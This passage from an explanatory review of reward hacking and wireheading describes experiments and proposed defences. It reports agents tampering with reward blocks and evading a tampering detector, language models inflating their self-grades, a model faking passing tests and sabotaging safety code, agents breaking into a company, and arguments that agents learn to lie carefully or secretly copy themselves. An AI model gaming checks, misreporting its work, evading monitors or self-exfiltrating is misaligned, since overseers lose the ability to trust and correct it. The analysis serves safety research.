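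| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the reward it read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| From ratings of its actions, seeking only the next rating | 26% or 18%, depending on the algorithm | 9.5 or 13.4 |
| From the true reward, which it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent probably reflects accidents. The 78 per cent is imprecise because the rate varied by about 20 per cent between training runs, but it is clearly far higher than 6 per cent.

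The first agent also altered its reward signal, though probably not deliberately in Herd and colleagues' sense. It chose actions by stored values and had no world model to predict what moving a block would do, so it most likely moved one by chance and learned to repeat the action, as a model-free rabbit keeper would.

The detector was a neural network that had learned to recognise tampering from examples. It reliably caught an agent that hadn't trained against it, but one that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, that agent tampered without setting off the detector.

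The agents that sought only the next rating threw blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for blocks. A very short horizon therefore reduced tampering but didn't eliminate it. The paper's remedy, decoupled approval, reduced it further.

### Playing the model instead of the game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside its own world model. In the task, taken from the video game Doom, the player dodges fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained a model to predict what the player would see next and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller to survive in this simulated game, without playing the real one.

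In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but neither trick works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the model's predictions were. With very little randomness, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, slightly worse than the 210 steps of random play. Part of that gap arose because the monsters in the model never fired at this setting, whatever the controller did. More randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit. The best controller survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

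*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as exploiting a flaw in the world model, which is different from creating one. The controller found actions whose results the model predicted wrongly, but it didn't alter its reward or its inputs, and it couldn't retrain the model. This would count as representation hacking only if the agent had introduced the error on purpose, for example by choosing misleading experiences for the model to learn from.

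The result still matters for an agent that relies on forecasts to reject a hack. Suppose the rabbit keeper's world model is far too optimistic about one plan in a thousand, predicting, for example, that whistling will fill the trough. A keeper that considers 10 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering such a plan, while one that considers 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. The keeper would choose the plan because it seemed to serve its present goals, and the rabbits would go hungry. If it kept learning, it would discover the mistake after trying the plan. It could then stop whistling, but it could not undo a permanent change to its own motivation system.

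### Language models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting gave language models direct control of a reward signal. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

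Each model trained under three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answered, and its reward was the true score.
- **Honest:** the model answered and then graded itself between 0 and 1, but its reward was still the true score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answered and graded itself, and the grade was its reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so each example came up about five times. Training made a response more likely if its reward was above a running average of earlier rewards, and less likely if it was below. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from letting the grade set the reward.

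Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average true score. When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation on summaries was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. On film reviews, grade inflation was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was near zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

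Africa and Ting interpret the 0.55 for summaries as ordinary overconfidence, but even good summaries seldom get ROUGE scores near 1, so a fair grade could look inflated. Higher grades also explain only part of the 0.37 difference between the two conditions. If the Honest summaries scored about 0.20, as Llama's did in the Control condition, the average grade would have risen from about 0.75 to 0.97, and worse summaries would account for the remaining 0.15.

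The paper's mathematical result helps explain why inflation might be greatest for summaries. If an agent can always give itself a reward of 1 and can earn at most r by honest work, it gains at least 1 − r at each step by inflating its grade, or at least 0.8 when r is 0.2. If honest work could reliably earn 1, the agent would gain nothing from inflation, as with the rabbit keeper's capped signal. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make the certain reward from inflation attractive earlier in training.

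Mistral still answered 75 per cent of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and grade inflation as two sources of reward. However, correct answers earned no extra reward in the Selfgrade condition, so Mistral may simply have kept the arithmetic ability it had before training.

In this experiment, the models altered their reward signal through a channel the researchers had built for them. One could therefore call the result a specification error, because the reward was defined as whatever grade the model gave. Africa and Ting call it wireheading because they treat the grade as a measurement of the answer's quality. Under either description, training could raise the grades without the model planning it.

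Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do it more subtly, and that raising a grade is a very simple hack. Separating the grade from the reward removed the immediate incentive to inflate it, but they warn that a model that understood its situation might still do so to influence whether people deploy it.

### Outside scorers and false inputs

In training on programming tasks, the reward often comes from running tests on the model's code. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model they had taught about possible cheats went on to use them in the company's real training environments. For example, it ended a program early with a code that signals success, to make the tests appear to pass. Learning to cheat also led it to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging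 code for safety research. The model got its reward by fooling an outside scorer, without setting out to change its own motivation.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer of their test worked.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four large language models on simple grid games converted into text. In one game, Tomato Watering, the agent can alter its own input by using a bucket to make every tomato look watered. This raises the reward the agent sees, but not a hidden score for the tomatoes it has really watered. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both.

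GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with using the bucket, but a model that had found the trick and kept using it should have come much closer to the maximum visible reward of about 55. The prompts also didn't explain the goal, so the model may have reached the bucket without intending to deceive itself. In another game, one model seemed to accept being switched off, judging by its score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an item to collect.

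All four models did well in Whisky Gold, where drinking from a flask brings a small reward but makes most later actions random. They evidently tended to avoid a self-modification that would have made them worse at the task. But the incentive to drink was small compared with the incentive to use a hack that gives more reward than the task.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models with reinforcement learning. In Boat Race, the models learned to collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. This is a specification error, because the models didn't alter their reward or their inputs. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train models on Tomato Watering, so they didn't find out whether reward would have made models choose the bucket more often.

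Cheating usually affects only the current task, but it can persist in agents that modify themselves. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) concerns agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that surrounds a language model and runs its tools and checks. Later versions inherit the changes, so tampering can accumulate. If an agent altered the checks that determine which versions are kept, it would come close to replacing its own reward function, even though it had changed only code outside the language model.

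### Do these results apply to brain-like agents?

None of these agents combines all the main parts of a brain-like design.

| Agent | Learned value function | World model used for planning | How it came to act as it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXIjs | No | Yes | Planning for reward |
| Ordinary reward learner in REALab | Yes | No | Learning from reward |
| Doom controller | No | No, it trained inside one | Selection for survival in the model |
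| Self-grading language models | No | No separate one | Imitating text, then learning from reward |
| Brain-like agent | Yes | Yes | Learning from reward |

Byrnes considers the last column the most important. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that when a language model does something skilful, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a person would do it in similar circumstances. Learning to predict human text leads directly to the model producing such text. People copy each other less directly. Someone who sees an admired friend skateboarding may take it up, but only because they want to, and Byrnes traces that desire to reward.

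He illustrates the point with guessed figures for a difficult mathematical proof. A model's chance of producing the proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after learning from text, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning. Learning from text would then account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increased.

Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to have more in common with MuZero, the game-playing program, than with a language model. If he is right, neither good nor bad behaviour by language models is strong evidence about how such an agent would behave. A language model might decline an easy hack because people in its training text would decline it, but a rabbit keeper that had learned only from reward would have no such habit. A language model might also start out giving itself generous grades because people do.

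Byrnes accepts that this contrast could weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning, and he cites reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. But he evidently still thought imitation mattered more in July 2026, when he published *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*.

But imitation can't explain all the results. Africa and Ting's Honest and Selfgrade models had learned from the same text, so the difference between them must come from the reward. Çağatan and Zhao's smaller models showed no comparable gap between visible and hidden scores until reinforcement learning began. The ordinary reward learner in REALab had never imitated anyone but still tampered in most episodes. A brain-like agent also learns from reward, so these results support Byrnes's expectation that one successful hack would make it want another.

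The language-model results are much weaker evidence about whether such an agent would hack itself for the first time. The self-grading models could choose their reward from the first round, so they didn't have to discover that option. A brain-like agent's first hack would depend on how its existing values apply to something it has never done, and hundreds of small updates to a model's grades don't test that.

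An experiment on an agent with a learned value function could. The agent would need a learned world model too, and would have to keep learning while it acted. It could feed simulated rabbits in a world like REALab, where two blocks store its reward. The researchers would:

1. fix the blocks in place while the agent learns to feed the rabbits;
2. freeze the value function and train the world model on recordings of moving blocks, until it correctly predicts how they change the reward;
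3. free the blocks and record what the agent does before it has received any raised reward;
4. restart value learning, move a block once so that the agent experiences the raised reward, then put the block back and watch what the agent does.

The three views predict different results:

| View | Before the agent experiences raised reward | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A capable reward learner seizes its reward | It moves a block | It moves a block |
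| Judging plans by present goals prevents the hack | It leaves the blocks alone | It still leaves them alone |
| Brain-like agents want reward only in part | It depends on what the agent has learned to value | It is more likely to move a block |

The way the agent scores its plans could by itself determine the result. MuZero adds up the rewards it predicts along a plan, then adds a learned value for the final state. An agent that scored plans this way would probably move a block as soon as its model predicted the extra reward, much as the AIXIjs agent went to the tile. An agent that scored predicted states only with its value function might leave the block alone. Testing both designs would show how much of the result depends on the scoring rule and how much on what the agent has learned to want.

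The researchers could also let some agents see the reward reading from the start and show it to others only after they had learned to value feeding rabbits. If the order of learning matters, as Byrnes suggests, the first group should move the blocks more often. Improving the world model between steps 2 and 3 would test Herd's expectation about better forecasters. Adding a second pair of blocks that stores a number with no effect on reward would help distinguish an agent that wanted reward from one that just liked pushing things.

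## Proposed defences and how each would work

Everitt and colleagues look for designs under which an agent gains nothing by tampering with its reward. Such a design should work no matter how capable the agent becomes, whereas a more capable agent may find a way around a barrier that blocks tampering.

One way to check a design is to draw an arrow from each part of the situation to whatever it influences. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the reward function's code to the total the agent maximises, the agent can't gain by changing the code. A chain doesn't prove that the agent can gain, because the influence along it may be nil. Having the agent judge plans by its present goals breaks the chain through the code, but the agent might still fake its inputs or prefer simulated rabbits to real ones. Other proposals try to prevent those problems, or to stop a learning agent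 from coming to want the hack.

### Treating reward as evidence

Designers can easily direct an ordinary reward learner by sending more reward when they are more satisfied, but the learner gains by faking the signal. An agent with a fixed goal about the world gains nothing from faking reward, but someone has to specify the goal. Everitt and Hutter tried to combine both advantages in value reinforcement learning. Their agent starts with several guesses about what its designers want and treats each reward as evidence about which guess is right.

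This doesn't help by itself, because the agent can fake the evidence. In the chess example, the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its designers value a loss at −1 and a 1/3 chance that they value it at 1. A neutral position is worth 0 on either guess. The agent could lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to always read 1. A reading of 1 after a loss fits only the guess that the designers value a loss at 1, so the agent becomes certain of that guess and scores its loss at 1.

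Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may take. For any state s, the agent makes two predictions about the reward r:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will read r, allowing for any tampering.
- C(r | s) is the probability that an honest sensor would read r, given the agent's guesses about the goal.

The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

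B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every possible r.

After the rigged loss, B assigns probability 1 to a reading of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3, so the constraint rules out the action. The agent is still allowed to lose with an unrigged sensor, but it values that at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent now prefers it to losing.

The constraint works because it stops the agent from expecting its own evidence to favour one guess over another. The value of a permitted action a then reduces to

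V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

where the sum runs over the possible states s and the possible goals u. The sensor's reading has dropped out, so the agent can't gain by faking it. The agent still learns, because the reading it actually gets can change its mind.

The designers have to give the agent predictions B and C that agree whenever the sensor is accurate, but they don't have to list the ways of tampering or find the part of a neural network that records whether the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter also assume that at least one action satisfies the constraint and that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them.

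The constraint doesn't forbid every deception. A sensor stuck at 0 satisfies it in the neutral position, where an accurate sensor would also read 0. The paper's claim that this sensor and one that swaps 1 and −1 also satisfy the constraint after a loss doesn't follow from its own definition. The swapped sensor would read 1 with probability 2/3, and an accurate one with probability 1/3. This error doesn't affect the main result.

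Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensors: an accurate one, one that reversed the reward's sign, one stuck at −3 and one stuck at 3. An ordinary reward learner always chose a sensor stuck at 3, the highest possible reward. The constrained agent worked out C from two states known to have accurate sensors. Under most settings, the constraint then limited it to accurate sensors. The experiment shows that an agent can compute the constraint in a small world where it can go straight to any state and already knows what every sensor does.

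The constraint causes a serious problem in a larger world, because it applies to every state an action might lead to, however unlikely. If the rabbit keeper thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that carrying hay would knock the camera askew and distort its reward, the constraint would forbid it to carry the hay. If every action had some such risk, the keeper could do nothing. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the two predictions could instead match on average across states, but leave this open. A looser rule might allow small biases that a capable agent could exploit.

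Everitt and Hutter's proof covers only one action followed by one reward, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent learns over months. It also covers only evidence about the goal. The constraint would stop the keeper from using a film to convince itself that its designers wanted something easier, but wouldn't necessarily stop it from changing its concept of a rabbit. Agents that learn goals by watching people or asking their advice have a similar weakness, since they could manipulate what they see or hear. Everitt and Hutter expect a version of the constraint could work for these agents too.

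### Scoring beliefs instead of pictures

Designers could base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its sensor readings. Suppose an agent that keeps rabbits puts up a screen and plays a film to its own camera. The film changes what the camera records, but it needn't change what the keeper believes about the rabbits, because the keeper knows that it put up the screen. Hibbard's 2012 proposal follows this idea by calculating utility from the agent's model of the world.

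Suppose the reward is 10 times the keeper's probability that the rabbits have eaten, and that this probability starts at 10 per cent. The camera shows rabbits eating 99 per cent of the time if they have eaten and 1 per cent of the time if they haven't. A genuine picture of rabbits eating therefore raises the keeper's belief to about 92 per cent and its reward to 9.2. The film would show the same picture whether or not the rabbits had eaten, so the keeper's belief stays at 10 per cent and its reward at 1.

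A keeper that updates its beliefs correctly can't gain on average by choosing where to look, because the possible rises and falls in its confidence cancel out. This depends on the form of the reward. If the rule gave a reward of 10 whenever the keeper was more than 90 per cent sure, a keeper that was already 95 per cent sure would do better to stay in the barn than to check, because checking would reduce its expected reward from 10 to 9.5.

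The keeper could also erase its memory of putting up the screen. It would then mistake the film for an accurate picture, and its belief would rise to 92 per cent. To reject that plan, the keeper has to score the future by its current beliefs about how the rabbits will be, not by what it will believe after the erasure.

The reward function has to find "the rabbits have eaten" inside the agent's world model, which Everitt and Hutter warn may be very hard if the model is a neural network that its designers can't interpret. If the model changes, the reward function could also misread it. Everitt and Hutter find Hibbard's argument convincing for an agent whose goal concerns the state of the world, but Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard demonstrated his solution to the delusion box problem only in specific cases.

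Belief-based reward protects only the inputs to the reward function. If the keeper maximises whatever reward its reward function will give in future, it can still replace the function. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine defences against tampering with the inputs and tampering with the function.

### Goals that a simulation can't satisfy

An agent with honest sensors and accurate beliefs might still prefer simulated rabbits, so Herd and colleagues propose defining the goal to exclude them. One approach is to require certain features. If the keeper counts only animals with all ten features of a rabbit, a simulation with four of them scores 0, and so do a million copies. But if one of the ten is an appetite for hay, a sick rabbit that has stopped eating also scores 0, just when it most needs care. The designers would need features that every real rabbit has and no simulation does, such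 as a living body descended from other rabbits, and the keeper would need to check for them reliably.

Everitt and Hutter identify a related problem for agents that have to infer their goal from reward. Self-delusion can directly achieve some of the possible goals, such as "make the camera show fed rabbits". While the camera is accurate, this goal earns the same reward as "feed the rabbits", so those rewards can't rule it out. The designers would have to exclude it from the start by allowing only goals that don't depend on the state of the sensors. That restriction would exclude the film but not simulated rabbits, since an agent can run a simulation and observe it accurately.

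Herd and colleagues think a simulation-proof goal may take little extra work, which is plausible if designers can give the agent a written definition that it applies as intended. But a brain-like agent learns its values, so the designers would also have to get the definition into its motivation system. Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that he doesn't know how to do this for a complicated idea described in ordinary language. He has ideas only for simpler targets, such as concrete concepts, things designers can check immediately, and people's feelings.

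### Rating actions the agent didn't take

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, lets the agent tamper but tries to ensure that tampering doesn't teach it to tamper more. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, the probabilities it gives to possible actions. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. The rating makes the *rated* action more or less likely in future. Everitt and colleagues describe the general idea as feedback on hypotheticals.

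Suppose the keeper is equally likely to carry hay, which deserves a rating of 1, or to move a block, which deserves 0. Moving the block adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step.

| Action taken | Action rated | Honest rating | Rating the keeper receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry hay | Carry hay | 1 | 1 |
| Carry hay | Move the block | 0 | 0 |
| Move the block | Carry hay | 1 | 11 |
| Move the block | Move the block | 0 | 10 |

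If the keeper learned only from ratings of what it had just done, carrying hay would score 1 and moving the block 10, so it would learn to move the block. With decoupled ratings, carrying hay averages (1 + 11) ÷ 2 = 6 and moving the block averages (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5. The false bonus raises both averages equally, so the difference between them is 1, the same as without the bonus. The difference is also 1 if the keeper moves the block nine times out of ten, when the averages are 10 and 9.

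The method assumes that tampering affects every action's rating in the same way. A cleverer keeper might reprogram the rating system to give 10 for moving the block and 0 for everything else. Carrying hay would then average 0.5 and moving the block 5, and the keeper would learn to tamper. The proof therefore applies better to crude tampering than to selective tampering, which a more capable agent is more likely to manage.

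The raters also have to judge an action without seeing its results. They may easily see that moving a block is wrong but miss a harmful line in a long program. Decoupled approval reduced tampering in REALab, but the agents there didn't plan with a world model, so the test doesn't show how a brain-like planner would respond.

Applying the method to a brain-like agent would also require controlling its attention. If credit goes to whatever thought is active, the agent has to be thinking about the rated action when the rating arrives. If it is still thinking about a block it has just moved, the block could get the credit instead.

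### Keeping value away from the reward signal

An agent can't want a high reward signal if it has no concept of one, so its designers could leave the signal out of all the world model's inputs. Learning would still adjust the keeper's values, but the world model would have no "reward signal" feature that could gain value.

This protection would be unstable in a capable agent. The keeper could read about reinforcement learning, inspect its own memory, or notice that its preferences change after certain events. It might then infer that it has a reward signal without ever observing one directly.

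The designers could instead let the keeper understand its reward but keep that knowledge from becoming attractive. Byrnes thinks that the order of learning and careful timing of credit assignment might reduce a weak wireheading drive, but that avoiding the drive altogether would probably need special techniques. He vaguely imagines finding the agent's concept of reward, or of feeling good, and disconnecting it from the circuits that predict value.

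Disconnecting one concept might not be enough. Suppose a green lamp on the reward computer lights up whenever the signal is high. The keeper's value predictor can no longer use its concept of the signal, but it can still use its concept of the lamp. If the lamp gains value, the keeper has a reason to control the lamp, and perhaps the computer behind it. The designers would have to find every concept that could stand in for reward, including new ones that formed as the keeper learned.

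These measures are meant to keep the agent from first deciding to hack. They would offer little protection once the keeper had hacked its reward, even by accident, and learned from the result.

### Separate predictors for separate drives

Byrnes suggests giving an agent a separate value predictor for each of its basic drives, which might include curiosity, concern for others and a wish to follow norms. The agent's total score for a plan combines the predictions. Designers can also see each prediction, so they might watch for warning signs even if they can't be sure what the agent has come to value.

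Here are two plans with invented scores:

| Plan | Rabbits' welfare | Designers' approval | Curiosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry hay | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Open the reward computer | 0 | 1 | 14 | 15 |

The total shows only that the keeper prefers to open the computer. The separate scores show that curiosity causes this preference and that the plan doesn't help the rabbits. The method can work even when the designers don't understand the plan. Byrnes gives the example of a mental habit that helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with fixing code. Value can pass back along such a chain while the predictors track which drive it came from.

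The designers could also halve the weight on curiosity. The score of the plan to open the computer would then fall from 15 to 8, and the keeper would immediately go back to carrying hay. A model-free game player would change its behaviour only gradually after a similar change to its reward function.

Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability" because it covers only the questions the designers chose in advance. A predictor might show that a plan resembles past rule-breaking, but not what the plan is. It also has to score plans unlike any it has learned from, and a plan to seize the reward computer may be one of them. Byrnes says that whether to trust the readings in a very powerful agent is essentially the same question as whether its learned values will generalise as intended. The predictors give designers more information, but they don't solve this generalisation problem.

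The agent may also search for plans that score well because the predictions about them are wrong. Suppose the designers reject every plan with a low predicted score for the rabbits' welfare. The keeper would then have a reason to find a plan that scored well but still left the rabbits hungry. Monitoring the predictors without rejecting plans gives the agent less reason to do this, but someone then has to notice the warning and act on it.

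### Why punishing bad behaviour may not be enough

In 2025 Byrnes argued that "behaviorist" reward functions would eventually lead capable brain-like agents to scheme. He uses the term for reward functions that depend only on behaviour and the state of the outside world, not on what the agent is thinking.

He argues that punishment for lying looks the same to an agent as punishment for getting caught. Suppose the rabbit keeper saves effort worth 1 by falsifying its feeding log and loses 5 if its designers notice. They catch half of its clumsy lies, so each is worth 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 on average. They catch only 5 per cent of its careful lies, so each of those is worth 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75 on average, and the keeper learns to lie carefully.

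Raising the penalty to 50 makes each of those lies worth −1.5 on average, but lies that the designers catch only 1 per cent of the time are still worth 0.5. Better inspection helps for as long as the designers can keep pace with the keeper. Byrnes worries that an agent that has learned a general preference for not getting caught might secretly copy itself to other computers as soon as it could get away with it.

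Better inspection might still be enough for an agent with limited abilities. An agent could also learn to value honesty itself if reward regularly came right after honest acts. Byrnes considered such replies in a written debate with himself and still concluded that such schemes would fail. His conclusion depends on the agent trying enough undetected misconduct to learn the difference between being honest and appearing honest.

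### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Byrnes wants to give brain-like agents rewards that respond to what the agent is thinking as well as to what it does. Thoughts can hold people back in a similar way, even without an outside penalty. For example, he imagines a button that would hurt aliens too far away for him ever to meet. Pressing it would have no outside consequences for him, but the thought of their suffering would be immediately unpleasant.

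*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* focuses on two such rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant for an agent when someone it admires thinks well of it. People also get a weaker version of this reward when they imagine such approval, which Byrnes identifies with pride. He suggests that people may imagine it thousands of times a day.

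A keeper with these rewards could reject a hack before trying it, because imagining its designers' reaction would be unpleasant, as would imagining hungry rabbits if its sympathy extended to animals. The same rewards could discourage the film, since the keeper would still believe the rabbits were hungry.

Byrnes divides the engineering into three parts. The agent needs concepts of human feelings that the designers can locate, it has to use them when it meets or thinks about people, and the resulting thoughts have to trigger the right rewards. He leans towards letting the agent learn from videos of people and then using interpretability methods to find the concepts. The agent would also talk with real people, whose reactions could supply approval. The designers would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

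Sympathy alone could be disastrous. In Byrnes's example, an agent that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, hacking their reward instead of its own. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would counter this by making the agent proud of being honest and respecting what people want.

An agent that seeks approval can get it by flattering or brainwashing people. Byrnes thinks an agent trained on one person's approval would more easily learn to *seem* honest than to be honest, because the person reacts to how it appears. He prefers to start with a built-in dislike of confusion and pleasure in understanding. An agent that enjoyed working things out might come to admire others who did the same and take pride in sharing the truth. He thinks his own scrupulousness about honesty developed in roughly this way, but one person's account of himself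 is weak evidence that the design would work.

The new rewards could also create new reasons for representation hacking. If thinking about someone's suffering is unpleasant, an agent can feel better by not thinking about it. Byrnes says that people partly decide whether to empathise with someone based on which feels better. A keeper could likewise avoid the hungry rabbits or stop treating them as creatures that can suffer. Penalising that thought wouldn't necessarily help, because the keeper might learn to think in a way the detector missed, and the training would again be rewarding appearances, this time in the agent's thoughts.

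Extreme power might also weaken the social drives. In a dialogue by Byrnes, a pessimist suspects that people are honest largely because they might get caught, a risk that a superintelligence would not face. An optimist answers that people can be proud of their honesty in private and will openly disagree even when it makes them unpopular. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a large imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of agent. He says his favourite plan for using them will probably fail, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

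### A harmless outlet for reward-seeking

*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that training may produce reward-seeking whatever designers do. It proposes directing that reward-seeking into a motive that is easy to satisfy. The motive is named after a dam's spillway, the channel that carries excess water safely past the dam.

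In this proposal for language models, developers teach the model to want a good score on its current task, alongside its wish to do what users intend, before reinforcement learning begins. If flawed tests then reward cheating, training should strengthen this limited wish instead of a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power. Once the model is in use, the developers tell it that it will get full marks whatever it does. The wish for a score should then stop affecting its choices, leaving its better motives to guide them.

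Redwood Research says that the "score" a model wants should be the quality of its work rather than a particular number stored on a computer. It compares the model to a student who takes pride in good work even if the teacher records the wrong grade. A model that wanted this kind of score would gain nothing by overwriting a stored number. The defence also requires the model to believe the developers' promises, care only about the present task, and keep these traits while in use.

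Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* roughly estimates how much protection satisfying an agent's preferences could offer. Suppose an agent already gets 99 per cent of the most it could want and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its developers will keep their promise. It should try to seize control only if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for the reward-maximising rabbit keeper.

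*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about an AI with a spillway motivation, then on 200 examples of that AI cheating because it had no guaranteed score. During reinforcement learning, they gave it programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program couldn't pass it. The model could see the tests, so it could get full marks by writing the expected answers directly into its program. Afterwards, the researchers promised it full marks and measured how often it still cheated on new problems.

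This defence was compared with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable, in the hope that it won't cheat once that instruction is removed.

| Training method | Approximate rate of cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with the 200 examples | 10% |
| Spillway, without the examples | 100% |
| Best general instruction to cheat | 50% |
| Instruction to cheat in the specific way available | 0% |

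The spillway result is encouraging but narrow. The 200 examples used the same kind of cheating that the flawed tests later rewarded, and in a real case developers may not be able to predict what kind that will be. The inoculated models had no similar preparation, which makes the comparison unfair to them. The spillway model was also already cheating about 40 per cent of the time when reinforcement learning began, so it had less cheating left to learn. This could partly explain its better result, though some other training runs didn't fit that explanation. Only ten problems were held back for evaluation, and the model gained no useful skill from tasks whose tests were all faulty.

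The model in this experiment exploited bad tests, which are a specification error. The experiment supports the idea of satisfying a model's wish for a score, but it doesn't test whether this prevents motivation hacking, because the model had no chance to change its own motivation system.

Satisfying some of an AI's motives can give the others more influence over what it does. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent dangerously ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy motives, the ambitious ones largely determine what the AI does, although it would still have a reason not to get caught. A satisfied model might also try less hard at its work. Redwood Research doesn't expect this method to control an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

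Brain-like agents pose a further problem because they keep learning while they act. If the keeper's designers satisfied it by sending the maximum reward every day, its learned values would gradually stop favouring one action over another, just as they would after a hack. The designers would have to satisfy its wish for a score without feeding that constant reward into its learning. The wish would also have to be satisfiable, and some of Olds's rats never seemed to get enough stimulation.

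### How the defences compare

No defence here covers every form of both kinds of hacking. The last column distinguishes experiments from arguments.

| Defence | Motivation hacking | Representation hacking | Tests or other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value reinforcement learning | Removes the gain from faking reward | Covers false evidence about the goal, but not redrawn concepts | Tested in a toy model with 20 states |
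| Belief-based rewards | Little protection if the agent can replace the reward function | Removes the gain from false inputs that the agent knows are false | Formal analysis and worked cases |
| Simulation-proof goals | Not designed for it | Stops simulations from counting, if the agent applies the definition correctly | Argument |
| Decoupled approval | Stops crude tampering with ratings from reinforcing itself | May help when false inputs raise all ratings equally | Tested on simulated agents in REALab |
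| Keeping value away from the reward signal | Could prevent the first hack | Little direct protection | Argument, with support from animal learning |
| Separate value predictors | Could reveal an attractive hack in advance | Could reveal some hacks, unless they also fool the predictors | Argument |
| Thought-dependent rewards | Could make planning a hack unpleasant | Could discourage false inputs, but may encourage avoidance | Argument, with human social drives as a model |
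| Spillway motivation | Could reduce the gain from seizing reward | Could reduce the wish to fake success | Tested on Llama 3.3 70B with faulty programming tests, not on self-modification |

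## Whether preventing hacking brings back drifting goals

Several defences against hacking keep something fixed, such as the goal an agent uses to score its plans. Herd and colleagues conclude that this creates a dilemma. An agent with fixed goals has less reason to hack itself, but those goals can change in meaning as its concepts change. An agent that learns its goals as people do copes better with new concepts, but its goals can drift, and it may come to want to hack itself.

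| | Goals learned as people learn them | Goals fixed by the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | A risk | Eliminated |
| Representation drift | Much less harmful | Possibly catastrophic |
| Motivation hacking | A risk | Less likely |
| Representation hacking | A risk | Less likely, if simulations can't satisfy the goal |
| Computing cost | Lower, because stored values guide many choices | Higher, because the agent has to forecast outcomes |

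### The believer who loses faith

Herd and colleagues use an example from Pärnpuu's thesis to explain why learned goals survive a change of world view. A Christian helps the poor in order to follow God's word and reach heaven, then loses their faith. People in this position often keep helping and find a new justification, such as general decency, although they would have no reason to continue if they had valued charity only as a route to heaven. Herd and colleagues think this happens because charity has acquired value of its own through its long association with the central goal.

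The believer might value heaven at 100 and charity at 90. An agent that recalculates everything from one fixed goal would cut the value of charity to 0 as soon as it stopped believing in heaven. An agent with stored values would still start from 90, but ordinary temporal-difference learning would gradually lower that value if charity no longer led to reward. The believer's charity therefore survives only if it has become rewarding in itself or if something else rewards it, such as the gratitude of the people they help. Herd and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and don't measure how often people keep their values.

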